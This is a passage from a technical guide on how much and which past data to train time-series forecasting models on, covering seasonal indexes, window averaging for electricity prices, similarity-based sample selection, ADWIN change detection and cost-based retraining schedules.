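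A seasonal index changes only when its season occurs. After *k* updates, an old value has a weight of (1 − γ)<sup>*k*</sup>, so with γ = 0.2 it keeps about half its weight after three updates. Three updates take three weeks for the bakery's Saturday index but three years for an index that covers Christmas week, which the rest of the year doesn't affect. By contrast, a weight that shrinks by 1% a day does so throughout the year.

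The indexes can still be noisy despite this long memory. If the shop kept one for each day of the year, each would be updated from a single noisy observation a year, and with γ = 0.2 its noise variance would settle at 100γ/(2 − γ), or about 11. That by itself exceeds the total error of the 15-day trailing average. With one index per week, updated from the weekly average, the variance falls to about 1.6. A smaller γ would also reduce the noise, but the indexes would adapt more slowly to a changing season. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, updating the seasonal component helped when the seasonal pattern evolved.

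An analyst can also easily erase the stored seasonal indexes by accident. If they restart the method on the last 90 days of data, the indexes for the other nine months have to start again from guesses.

A neural network can lose the season in another way, when the recent values it takes as input cover less than one cycle. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, show that a forecaster with nothing but the last *S* steps of a cycle of length *L* has an average squared error of at least

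*v*<sub>u</sub>(1 − *S*/*L*)

where *v*<sub>u</sub> is the least uncertainty that remains about any part of the cycle outside the input. A trained network is not strictly bound by this limit, because its parameters may store the missing part. In practice that often wasn't enough. Cakiroglu and colleagues gave six types of network only the last 12 readings and compared them with a rule that repeats the latest complete cycle. The rule had 8% to 44% lower squared error on four of seven datasets. On one with quarter-hourly readings and a daily cycle, cutting the input from a day to three hours raised the networks' average error from 0.332 to 0.834, while the copying rule scored 0.427.

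Copying failed on the other three datasets. In two of them the cycle was weak or hidden by a trend, and the third was a set of weather variables whose cycles differed in length. The shop would also do badly by copying demand from the same date last year, because that figure includes all of that day's noise. The expected squared error would be 100 + 2*v*.

### How many cycles a model needs

With less than a full cycle of data, a model cannot reliably separate a trend from a season. If the shop opens in mid-January and fits a model in mid-July, its data show six months of rising demand. A straight line accounts for 98.5% of the wave's variation over that period, and day-to-day noise largely hides the rest. Extended to the following January, the line predicts demand 73 units above the annual mean, but the true figure is 20 below it.

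A full cycle of data shows that demand came back down, but identifying a trend still requires comparing the same season in different years. The textbook chapter *Know your time series* gives a minimum of 9 quarters or 17 months for seasonal exponential smoothing, five observations more than one cycle, and later recommends 24 months for a monthly pattern. The lower figures are the fewest observations that make the calculation possible. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, stress that reaching such minimums does not guarantee adequate estimates, and that how much more data a model needs depends on how noisy the data are.

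Yearly events are the hardest to estimate. Five years of daily sales contain more than 1,800 observations but only five Christmases. If the shop estimates the Christmas effect by averaging those five days, noise contributes 20 to the squared error, and adding the days around them wouldn't help because they are not Christmas. One bad record also distorts the estimate a lot. *Know your time series* describes a shop that runs out of stock at Christmas, so its recorded sales wrongly suggest that demand will collapse the following year. The chapter advises against discarding everything older than five years, partly because estimates for such events would be worse. For a modified product with little history, it suggests borrowing the seasonal pattern from the earlier version or from the product category.

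Calendar inputs cannot make up for missing months, as with the bakery's Christmas rush. Sine and cosine terms produce a forecast for those months, but it may be useless. Suppose the shop fits its wave to the last 90 days. The expected squared error is about 10 for tomorrow, as good as the best trailing average, but about 550 for a date half a year from the middle of the window, even though the formula is correct. Over 90 days the wave is nearly a gentle curve, and small errors in fitting its shape become large errors on the other side of the year.

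Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels*, had to train their models on 90 days at a time because their electricity data began in November 2023. The models were built from decision trees and used calendar, holiday and weather inputs. They forecast summer from spring data, and both autumn and the next winter from the previous winter's data. Over the full year from March 2024, the better of two such models had a mean percentage error of 14.7% for Swiss postal-code areas, compared with 9.8% for a forecast that used the average load at the same time of day over the previous seven days. For British substations, the errors were 20.2% and 15.0%.

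Missing seasons are a plausible cause, but the comparison does not isolate their effect, because the seven-day average used new data every day while each tree model stayed fixed for a season. When demand was high, the tree models were slightly better than the seven-day average at substations and clearly better on the smaller local feeders.

### Backtests without a returning season

A test on past data can rank the methods wrongly if it covers too little of the cycle. Suppose the shop compares a 90-day trailing average with the average of the same 15 days in three earlier years, and that yearly shifts have a standard deviation of 4. The table gives each method's expected squared error for two test periods.

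| Test period | Last 90 days | Same season, three earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July to mid-September | 19 | 24 |
| Full year | 108 | 24 |

During the two months after the peak, the last 90 days include both the rise and the fall, so their average happens to be close to current demand. Forecasts based on earlier years still have the full error from the yearly shifts, and a test limited to these months leaves out their advantage at other times of year. An analyst who trusted this summer test would choose the method with more than four times the other's error over the whole year.

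Automatic model selection based on recent errors can repeat this mistake. In October, a short window of past errors contains no cold days, so training a model on three winters does not improve its score.

A fair test therefore needs at least one complete cycle of training data before the first forecast, and another complete cycle to forecast. Even this test understates the value of a long history, because with two years of data, every forecast in the second year has only one earlier example of its season. The shop's same-season average would then have an expected squared error of 39, compared with 24 once it had three earlier years.

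The number of years in the test also limits what can be learned from it. All 365 forecasts in a test year share the same yearly shift, so they provide only one measurement of how far that year departs from earlier ones. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, there is about a one-in-four chance that their contribution to the error in a single test year will be less than a tenth of its true average.

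## Combining short and long histories, and choosing past data by similarity

A backtest that covers only a few yearly cycles can't reliably identify the best training window. A forecaster can instead fit the same model on several windows and average the forecasts.

### Averaging across windows

The kiosk has 20 days of sales since the office opened and 80 days from before, with daily noise that has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose it makes one forecast from the last 20 days and another from all 100, then averages the two. Each recent day then has a weight of 3% and each older day 0.5%. Together the older days have 40% of the weight, so if the office added *d* sandwiches a day, the forecast is 0.4*d* too low on average. Noise contributes 2, and the expected squared error is

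2 + (0.4*d*)²

The table compares this with each window alone and with an average over every window from 20 to 100 days.

| Sandwiches added per day | Last 20 days | All 100 days | Average of the two | Average of all windows, 20 to 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 65.0 | 18.0 | 36.9 |

With a shift of 4, the two-window average (4.56) does slightly better than the best single window (4.61), and the kiosk can calculate the average without knowing when the shift happened or how large it was.

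The squared error of the averaged forecast equals the mean of the two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. Averaging therefore never has a higher expected squared error than picking one of the two windows at random. It can still be much worse than picking the right window, as when the office adds 10 sandwiches.

Averaging over every window works less well here unless the shift is close to zero. Most windows of 20 to 100 days contain more old days than recent ones, so the old days get 60% of the weight.

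In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows* (2011), Pesaran and Pick derived exact errors for cases like the kiosk's. They proved that the averaged forecast always has a smaller bias than the forecast from the longest window in the average, though its variance can be larger. They also ran 10,000 simulations comparing averaging with estimating the date of the break and training only on later data. Averaging had the lower error when the break was smaller than the standard deviation of the noise, and estimating the date was better when the break was equal to it. On weekly returns for 20 stock-index futures, averaging had the lowest error overall, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

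### Window averaging for electricity prices

The largest body of evidence on window averaging comes from electricity markets, where a daily auction sets the next day's 24 hourly prices. Forecasters usually fit a separate model for each hour, so a 28-day window gives each model only 28 observations. *A note on averaging day-ahead electricity price forecasts across calibration windows* (Hubicka, Marcjasz and Weron, 2018) found that averaging forecasts from windows of 28 to 728 days beat selecting a single "optimal" length, and that averaging across only a few carefully selected windows was better still.

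*Selection of Calibration Windows for Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron, 2018) extended the range to 1,092 days and tested three markets: Nord Pool in northern Europe, PJM in the United States, and the German-Austrian part of the EPEX exchange. The table gives mean absolute errors for the larger of the paper's two autoregressive models.

| Training data | Nord Pool | PJM | EPEX |
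|---|---|---|---|
| Last 28 days | 3.35 | infinite | 7.56 |
| Last 56 days | 2.05 | 3.37 | 5.13 |
| Last 364 days | 2.05 | 3.09 | 4.62 |
| Last 728 days | 2.00 | 3.12 | 4.65 |
| Last 1,092 days | 1.96 | 3.16 | 4.74 |
| Average of all windows, 56 to 1,092 days | 1.93 | 3.05 | 4.59 |
| Average of 56, 84, 112, 714, 721 and 728 days | 1.85 | 2.99 | 4.59 |

Among the single windows listed, three years worked best in Nord Pool and one year in the other two markets. Averaging the forecasts from three short and three long windows beat the best listed window in each market, by about 5% in Nord Pool, 3% in PJM and 0.5% in EPEX. In EPEX, a few window lengths not in the table did slightly better than any average, but a forecaster would have been unlikely to pick them in advance. Marcjasz and colleagues conclude that relying on one window is risky because its relative performance varies so much between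 datasets.

These models used prices transformed with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which leaves ordinary values almost unchanged and compresses extreme ones much as a logarithm does, but also works for negative prices. The transformation greatly reduced the harm from old data. With raw PJM prices, the three-year window's error was 28% higher than the one-year window's, but with transformed prices it was only 2% higher. Marcjasz and colleagues suggest that the longer windows included price spikes from a more volatile period. If so, a few extreme days caused most of the extra error, and compressing those prices worked better than discarding all the data around them.

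The transformation also helps explain why the 28-day fits had such large errors. Converting a forecast back to a price involves an exponential, so a badly estimated model can produce an enormous price. In PJM, the smaller model had an error of 68.4 with 28 days of data, against 3.25 with two years, and the larger model's error was infinite. Fits on raw prices were also poor at 28 days, but the larger model's error was only 5.14. A six-window average that included 28 days still had an error of 13.8 for the smaller model, so Marcjasz and colleagues recommend using windows of at least 56 days. Taking the median of the six forecasts would also limit the effect of a single extreme forecast.

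How short the training window can be depends on the model. Fezzi and Mosetti (2020), in *Size Matters*, tested eleven models on Nord Pool and Italian prices. In Nord Pool, a two-parameter regression fitted on extremely short samples was the best model for 13 of the 24 hours. Marcjasz and colleagues' larger models did best there with three years of data. The difference fits the rule that the best window grows with the number of parameters.

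In *Forecasting electricity prices in the day-ahead market*, Zaborowski and Weron compared averaging across windows with choosing a window by detecting breaks, using four European markets and a test period from 2023 to 2025. Some of the averages selected their windows with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero. A lasso average ranked first across the four markets by mean absolute error, and none of the top five methods used break detection. By root mean squared error, another penalised average ranked first, a break-detection method second and a plain 728-day window third. Rankings do not show how far apart the methods were, and the plain window's third place suggests that the gains were uneven.

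Window averaging is still used. *From electricity prices to profits* (2026), a study of trading with batteries, applies it to three of its four methods for forecasting the range of possible prices.

### Reweighting two models by their latest errors

An equal average keeps giving weight to a model that has gone wrong. Liu, Godahewa and colleagues (2023), in *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting*, instead change the weights after every forecast. They train one model on the full history and another on the last 200 observations. In the simpler of their two schemes, error contribution weighting, the weights depend on each model's latest error *e*:

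weight of recent-history model = *e*<sub>full</sub>² / (*e*<sub>full</sub>² + *e*<sub>recent</sub>²)

If the full-history model was wrong by 4 units and the recent-history model by 2, the recent-history model gets 16/20, or 80%, of the weight, and the full-history model gets the remaining 20%.

Suppose the electricity supplier uses this scheme with a 90-day model and a three-year model. On the last mild day of October, both are wrong by 50 MW, so the scheme weights them equally for the first cold day. The 90-day model includes no heating effect and is 960 MW too low at 4 °C. Even if the three-year model is exactly right, the combined forecast is 480 MW too low. The next day, the scheme gives almost all the weight to the three-year model. It therefore corrects the problem one day late when forecasting a day ahead, and a week late when forecasting a week ahead.

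A single error is also a noisy measure of which model is better. If two equally good models make independent, normally distributed errors, one of them gets more than 90% of the weight about 41% of the time. The second scheme, gradient descent weighting, reacts more slowly. Both weights start at one half, and after each forecast they move a small step in the direction that would have reduced the latest squared error. The weights do not have to add up to one, so the scheme can also correct for both models being too low. The paper's formula multiplies by the squared error, but the derivative contains the signed error, so the formula is worth checking before implementing it.

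Liu and colleagues tested both schemes on simulated data, using LightGBM (a program that fits boosted decision trees) for the two underlying models. The table gives average root mean squared errors over 2,000 series for each type of drift.

| Method | Sudden | Incremental | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, full history | 0.92 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| LightGBM, last 200 observations | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
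| Best simple statistical model | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Error contribution weighting | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Gradient descent weighting | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Reweighting accounts for only part of the improvement over LightGBM, because each scheme also averages several versions of its forecast, from models trained with extra weight on recent observations. With full-history data, exponential weights alone cut LightGBM's error under sudden drift from 0.92 to 0.74. The simulated drift may be mild. Each simulated series is made by joining two series from the same autoregressive process, with different starting values and random seeds, so it is unclear how much the relationship between past and future values changes.

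Liu and colleagues leave recurring drift out of the tests, arguing that calendar inputs handle it easily. Those inputs do work for the bakery's Saturdays, but not for the café's bridge closures, which don't follow a calendar.

Related methods differ in when they start combining models and how much past data they use. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, wait until a monitoring test detects a break, then combine a full-sample model with one trained on later data. El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, continually reweight several price models by their recent performance. Their system's root mean squared errors were 11% to 12% lower than those of established models, but it also used a new network design and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of reweighting.

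### Weighting or sampling by age

Weighting by age combines recent and older data in a single model. For the kiosk whose mean sales take a random step each day, the best of all possible weightings of past sales reduces a day's weight by about 5% for each day of age. Its expected squared error is about 5.0, compared with 5.8 for the best sliding window, because days lose weight gradually as they age instead of dropping out all at once.

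The same weights would be useless for a yearly season, because sales from this time last year would have less than one ten-millionth of the weight of today's sales.

In sampling by age, the forecaster draws whole months at random, with newer months more likely to be drawn, and trains on the selected months with equal weight. An old month therefore counts fully in some refits and not at all in others. Chalvatzis (2026), in *Which Past Matters?*, tested this by forecasting the returns of up to 1,000 US stocks over the next 5 to 120 minutes. The model was a transformer, a type of neural network, that compared all the stocks at one moment.

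Chalvatzis used four policies for choosing the training data:

- the latest months, without gaps;
- uniform sampling, in which every month in a longer pool is equally likely;
- recency sampling, in which a month's chance of selection halves with every six months of age;
- recency sampling with three validation periods, used to decide how long to train.

Each policy selected 6, 12 or 24 months, making twelve configurations. The sampled months came from pools of 12, 24 and 36 months respectively. In a 12-month pool, recency sampling has about a 15% chance of drawing the newest month first and about a 4% chance of drawing the oldest first. After the validation step, every final model also trained on the latest two months. Chalvatzis refitted all twelve configurations for each of the 22 test months from January 2025 to October 2026, or 264 refits in total.

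The scores below are rank correlations between forecast and actual returns, multiplied by 100, after removing movements shared across the market. A score of zero means the forecasts ranked the stocks no better than chance.

| Training data | 5 min | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 6 months | 1.35 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 6 months, recency sampling | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
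| 6 months, uniform sampling | 1.05 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Latest 24 months | 1.06 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 12 months, uniform sampling | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 24 months, uniform sampling | 1.48 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Average of all twelve forecasts | 1.53 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

For forecasts 5 to 15 minutes ahead, the best individual model used six months of recency sampling. Recency sampling with three validation periods was best at 20 to 30 minutes, and uniform sampling was best at 60 and 120 minutes. The average of all twelve models beat every individual model only at 15, 20 and 25 minutes.

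Chalvatzis warns that these results do not isolate an effect of recency, because larger samples also came from longer pools and one policy used a different validation procedure. At 5 minutes, the six-month recency sample beat the latest six months even though its data were older on average, which suggests that some older months helped. The most direct test of recency compares recency sampling with uniform sampling of the same number of months, because both use the same pool and validation procedure. At 5 minutes, recency sampling did better than uniform sampling with six months of data (1.90 to 1.05) but worse with 24 months (1.15 to 1.48).

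The differences are also uncertain. At 5 minutes, the 95% interval for the monthly advantage of six-month recency sampling over the latest six months runs from −0.01 to 1.23. Each refit used one random draw of months and the same initial network settings. Accuracy also changed sharply during the test. The averaged forecast's 5-minute score fell from 3.72 in the first half of 2025 to 0.28 in the second.

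### Training on days that resemble tomorrow

Weighting past data by age cannot favour last January over last July when forecasting this January. A forecaster can instead compare past days with what is known about the day ahead, such as its predicted temperature, and train on the closest matches. The supplier could then train on last winter's cold days and skip the summer.

Serafin and Nitka (2025), in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested a method of this kind called ARHNN, short for autoregressive hybrid nearest neighbours. To forecast the German price for 6 p.m. tomorrow, it works as follows:

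1. Describe tomorrow and each of the past 728 days by the same eight numbers. Four are prices from the day before: the 6 p.m. price, the last hour's price, the lowest and the highest. The others are forecast demand minus wind and solar power, and the prices of coal, gas and carbon permits.
2. Put these numbers on a common scale and calculate the distance between tomorrow and each past day, as the square root of the sum of squared differences.
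3. Keep the *k* closest days.
4. Fit a linear regression on those days only, and use it to forecast tomorrow's price.

The best *k* changes over time, so the full method repeats these steps for each day in a recent validation period and records which *k* would have given the smallest error. It then forecasts tomorrow's price with each recorded *k* and averages the results. Serafin and Nitka also tested simpler versions that fix *k* at 182 or 364, or that keep every day and weight each one by the inverse of its distance.

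They compared all of these with ordinary windows in the German, Spanish and New England markets from 2021 to 2024, a period that included the energy crisis. The table gives root mean squared errors for four of the twelve combinations of market and year.

| Training data | Germany 2022 | Germany 2023 | Spain 2023 | New England 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 728 days | 50.5 | 29.3 | 19.3 | 15.9 |
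| Average of six windows | 43.8 | 23.9 | 17.2 | 14.2 |
| 182 closest days | 43.0 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.1 |
| All days, weighted by distance | 46.5 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 14.0 |
| Full ARHNN | 41.9 | 22.6 | 17.4 | 12.8 |

Full ARHNN beat every window method in every combination except Spain in 2023. Serafin and Nitka infer that averaging contributes most to its accuracy, but selection appears to matter more in their German results. Using the 182 closest days instead of all 728 cut the error by 6% to 22%, depending on the year. Averaging over several values of *k* cut it by only about another 1% to 3%.

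The number of days kept, *k*, makes a large difference. With *k* fixed at 182, selection beat the six-window average in ten of the twelve combinations. With *k* at 364, it did so in only two, and weighting by distance won in three. The best *k* was usually 100 or less in volatile periods and between 200 and 300 when prices were lower.

More accurate forecasts did not always lead to higher earnings. Serafin and Nitka simulated a battery that bought and sold electricity using each forecast. In Spain in 2022, the battery earned €4,422 with an average over all windows from 56 to 728 days and €4,154 with ARHNN, although ARHNN's root mean squared error was about 5% lower. A battery's profit depends mainly on picking the cheapest and most expensive hours of the day, and a forecast can identify those hours correctly even when its price level is wrong.

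An earlier study of German prices, *Calibration window selection based on change-point detection for forecasting electricity prices*, is a reason for caution about the size of these gains. Nasiadka, Nitka and Weron (2022) divided the last 728 days into periods of similar behaviour and kept only those whose median price fell within the middle 95% of prices since the latest change.

| Method | Root mean squared error |
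|---|---|
| Last 728 days | 8.29 |
| Original version of ARHNN | 7.86 |
| Last 728 days, transformed prices | 7.73 |
| Selected periods, transformed prices | 7.60 |
| Average of six windows, transformed prices | 7.10 |
| Average of three short windows and the selected periods, transformed prices | 7.08 |

Transforming the prices helped more than selecting days with ARHNN. After this transformation, selecting periods lowered the error by a further 1.7%, which was not statistically significant, while averaging six windows lowered it by 8.2%. Serafin and Nitka put their data on a common scale but do not describe compressing extreme prices. Part of the gain they found from selection may therefore come from leaving out days with price spikes, and might shrink if they also transformed the prices.

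### Choosing what counts as similar

Selecting past days by similarity works only if the comparison includes whatever changes the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. In a town that has replaced its gas boilers with heat pumps, a 4 °C day from ten years ago matches a 4 °C day now on temperature, but electricity demand responds differently. The café's ordinary mornings and its bridge-closure mornings can also match on weekday and weather. If the comparison includes the previous day's sales, the model can match days in a new closure to days in an earlier one, starting on the second day, provided the pool of past days goes back far enough. A 728-day pool would not include a closure from three years ago.

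Adding more variables can make selection worse, because few past days match on all of them. For this reason, Serafin and Nitka left the day of the week and some past prices out of the distance measure. Including slow-moving variables such as gas and carbon prices probably also makes the method favour recent data, because days with similar values tend to be close together in time.

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, measure similarity by how well models perform on different days. They give each past observation *t* a weight *q*<sub>t</sub>, with the weights adding up to one, and prove a bound that, with constants and smaller terms left out, has the form

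future error ≤ weighted training error + discrepancy + √(Σ *q*<sub>t</sub>²)

The discrepancy is the largest gap, across all models in the chosen family, between a model's expected loss at the next step and its weighted expected loss on the past data. It represents drift error, while the last term represents estimation error and equals 1/√*n* when *n* observations share the weight equally. The bounds for sliding windows have a similar form, but here the weights can go to any past observations, even if they are not consecutive.

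The main example is a process that moves around a ring of positions. At each step it goes one place forward or back, with probabilities that depend on its current position. Suppose there are twelve positions and 1,200 past steps, about 100 of them from the current position. Weighting all the steps equally mixes twelve different rules. Putting all the weight on the 100 steps from the current position makes the discrepancy zero, however old those steps are, but the smaller sample makes the last term about three and a half times as large.

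A forecaster can't measure the discrepancy directly because the next observation hasn't happened yet. Kuznetsov and Mohri assume that the latest *s* observations resemble the next one. For each past observation, they compare each model's squared error on it with that model's average squared error over the latest *s* observations, and take the largest difference across the family of models. They then choose the weights and the model together, so that observations with large differences get little weight unless that would leave too few to learn from.

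This assumption fails just before a season changes. At the end of October, the supplier's latest 30 days are all mild, so the method would favour other mild days and give little weight to last winter, even if the weather forecast shows a cold week. ARHNN avoids this problem because it compares past days with predictions for tomorrow, but it selects the wrong days if those predictions are wrong.

### When the past contains no match

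A nearest-neighbour method always returns *k* days, even if none of them is close. The method of Nasiadka and colleagues can reject data instead. They found that it kept far fewer observations when prices became erratic in spring 2020, so the model had the least data when prices were hardest to predict.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues faced the same problem with whole seasons in their load study. They matched each season to the closest earlier one by comparing demand patterns at a few locations excluded from the final test. Cold months resembled one another, but the records contained no earlier summer, so the closest match for summer was spring.

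Selecting similar days can also make forecasts for extreme conditions worse. Suppose the supplier has 150 winter days with temperatures spread evenly between 12 °C and −5 °C, and the temperature forecast for tomorrow is −15 °C. Demand rises in a straight line as the temperature falls, with daily noise that has a standard deviation of 100 MW. If the supplier fits its model on all 150 days, its estimate of tomorrow's average demand has a standard error of about 32 MW. If it uses only the 30 coldest days, the standard error is about 220 MW, because those days cover barely three degrees, too narrow a range to estimate the slope well. The selected days would be better if the line bends in the cold, for example because heaters reach their maximum output, but the supplier can't learn from its records what happens at −15 °C.

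The grid operator MISO was in this position before Winter Storm Elliott. A forecaster who selects data by similarity can at least detect the problem by checking whether tomorrow's closest matches are much less similar than the closest matches usually were on earlier days. If they are, fitting on the full history and allowing for a wider range of outcomes is safer than relying on the selected days.

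## Detecting a change and restarting from new data

Averaging across windows and selecting similar days both keep old data available for every refit. A forecaster can instead keep one model until conditions change, then start again from new data. The procedure is a loop:

1. Monitor the incoming data or the model's forecast errors.
2. Declare a change when recent values differ from earlier ones by more than chance would explain.
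3. Discard the data from before the change.
4. Wait until enough new data have arrived.
5. Refit the model on the new data and return to step 1.

Detecting a change and restarting from new data suits large, permanent changes. When the office next door adds 10 sandwiches a day to the kiosk's sales, dropping the old data after 20 days cuts the expected squared error from 65 to 5. Smaller changes are harder to detect and less harmful to ignore. In the tests on electricity prices, averaging across windows often did better than detecting breaks.

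### How ADWIN detects a change

One of the best-known change detectors is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that the user does not have to guess how fast conditions change. It keeps a window of recent values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. After each new value, it tries every way of cutting the window into an older part with *n*<sub>0</sub> values and a newer part with *n*<sub>1</sub>. It declares a change if, for any cut, the averages of the two parts differ by at least

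√(½ × (1/*n*<sub>0</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>1</sub>) × ln(4*n*/δ))

Here *n* is the total number of values, and the user chooses δ. After declaring a change, ADWIN drops the oldest values until no cut exceeds the threshold. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change.

Suppose the electricity supplier records a 1 for every hour in which its forecast is off by more than 10%, and a 0 otherwise. Over the past 2,000 hours, 10% of the values were 1. If the share of 1s jumps to 30%, ADWIN with δ = 0.002 would typically detect the change after about 210 hours, or nearly nine days. If the share rises only to 20%, detection would typically take about 1,290 hours, or 54 days.

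While the true mean stays constant, the probability that ADWIN wrongly shortens the window at any one step is at most δ. With hourly checks and δ = 0.002, this limit would allow about 18 false alarms a year, but the actual number should be much lower because the threshold allows for the noisiest possible data between 0 and 1. Bifet and Gavaldà also show that if the true means of the two parts differ by more than twice the threshold, ADWIN detects the change and shortens the window with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

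Both guarantees assume independent observations, but forecast errors tend to come in runs, since one bad temperature forecast can cause errors all day. These runs make false alarms more likely. *Autoregressive based Drift Detection Method* (2022) deals with this by modelling the error rate as a time series that depends on its own past values. The method's false-alarm rate was very low in a comparison with seven other detectors on eleven datasets. After an alarm, the method keeps the old model and combines it with the new one, giving the old model less weight when the change is larger.

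### Waiting for enough new data

*Learning under Concept Drift* points out that an alarm always comes after the change, because most detectors need a minimum number of new observations. When the alarm comes, the forecaster may still have too little new data to fit a model. Refitting immediately risks fitting noise, but the outdated model stays in use until the forecaster refits.

Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, propose a test called CALIPER that estimates from the data alone when enough have arrived. It relies on the tendency of many physical processes to develop similarly from similar states. After an alarm, it repeats four steps with each new observation:

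1. Put all observations since the alarm on a common scale. Set aside the latest one as a test, and pair each earlier state with the state that followed it.
2. Give each pair a weight of *e*<sup>−θ*r*</sup>, where *r* measures how far its first state is from the state just before the test observation. A larger θ concentrates the weight on the closest matches. Continue only if, at θ = 16, the weights are equivalent to at least 3(*d* + 1) equally weighted pairs, where *d* is the number of variables.
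3. For seven values of θ from 0 to 16, fit a weighted linear regression, predict the test observation and add the error to a running total for that θ.
4. If the totals never rise as θ increases, refit the forecasting model. Otherwise, wait for the next observation.

With five variables, step 2 requires the equivalent of 18 close matches. When data are scarce, regressions that concentrate on the closest matches are too noisy to outperform one fitted on all the data. Once they outperform it, the data contain enough detail to train a flexible model. CALIPER checks this without training the forecasting model, so it adds almost no computing time.

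The table gives a small neural network's mean squared errors after ADWIN alarms, averaged over forecasts 1, 15 and 30 steps ahead. The alternatives were to wait for a fixed number of observations or to update the network continually without restarting it.

| Dataset | CALIPER | 128 observations | 512 observations | 2,048 observations | Continual updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human motion | 7.11 | 9.89 | 23.89 | 11.05 | 412.61 |
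| Simulated chemical plant | 1.79 | 2.04 | 1.80 | 2.26 | 3.70 |
| Car sensors | 2.09 | 2.17 | 2.20 | 2.08 | 2.41 |
| Chaotic systems | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 71.75 |

Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that CALIPER consistently matches or beats the best fixed size. Their full results with ADWIN, which cover four types of model on each dataset, are more mixed. CALIPER had a lower squared error than every fixed size in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and continual updating beat it in four. CALIPER is useful mainly because nobody knows the best size in advance. Its error was at most 16% higher than the best fixed size's, whereas each fixed size was at least 64% worse than the best one in some combination.

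The method would be of little use to the kiosk, whose sales vary independently around a constant mean, so concentrating on similar days only adds noise. The test might pass early by chance, or never pass. Fujiwara and colleagues also note that their theory does not cover series strongly influenced by outside factors missing from the data, and that close matches are hard to find when there are many variables. None of their comparisons includes a model refitted on data from both before and after the alarm, so the results show how long to wait after discarding old data, but not whether to discard it.

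### Comparing the cost of refitting with the cost of waiting

A detector such as ADWIN ignores what a refit costs in computing, staff time and the risk of deploying a new model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, choose refit dates to minimise

total cost = number of refits × cost of one refit + cost of all forecast errors

Suppose a refit costs the supplier €2,000, and each week of age adds €100 a week to the cost of the model's errors. If the supplier refits every *k* weeks, the average weekly cost in euros, beyond that of a fresh model's errors, is

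2,000/*k* + 100(*k* − 1)/2

The weekly cost is lowest at an interval of about *k* = √(2 × 2,000/100), or 6.3 weeks. Refitting every six weeks costs €583 a week, compared with €2,000 for weekly refits and €1,327 for refits every 26 weeks. If a refit cost four times as much, the best interval would only double.

Regol and colleagues prove that the best plan over *T* periods has at most *T* − √*R* refits. *R* is the cost of a refit divided by the most that training one period later could change the cost of errors in a single period. For the supplier, *R* is 20, so the limit over 52 weeks is 47 refits, far above the eight or so in the example. Over five weeks, the limit is below one, so the supplier's best plan has no refits.

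Real models do not lose accuracy this steadily, so Regol and colleagues forecast how accurate current and future models will be. They fit a simple regression to the accuracy of earlier models. Its inputs are when each model was trained, when it was used, the gap between the two, and measures of how the data had shifted. They then estimate the range of possible total costs with and without a refit now, and refit if doing so gives the lower 95th percentile.

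The table shows results for predicting whether Australian electricity prices would rise or fall. A cost of 1 is equivalent to getting every prediction in one period wrong. The best possible plan uses knowledge of future accuracy that no forecaster has.

| Method | Refits at a cost of 0.9 each | Total cost | Refits at a cost of 0.1 each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
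| Cost-based rule | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best possible plan | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN triggered one refit on average at both the high and the low refit cost, which was too many at the high cost and too few at the low one. Over a range of refit costs on seven datasets, the cost-based rule's total cost was 0.4% to 18% lower than ADWIN's. The rule was the best method on six datasets and a close second on the seventh, flight delays. All seven datasets involved predicting categories rather than amounts.

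Seasons complicate the calculation because an old model can become accurate again without being refitted. A model fitted on winter data may do badly in July and well again the following January. A straight-line relationship between a model's age and its accuracy cannot represent that recovery, although the measures of data shift may capture part of it.

### Refitting on an alarm in computing systems

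Some of the direct comparisons between refitting on an alarm and refitting on a schedule come from computer operations. In 2024, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues tested models that detect anomalies in internet traffic and server data, comparing both training windows and refit schedules. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of anomalies found with the share of warnings that were correct.

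| Model and data | Never refitted | Full history | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, internet traffic | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Autoencoder, servers | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Spectral residual, internet traffic | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Spectral residual with neural network, internet traffic | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
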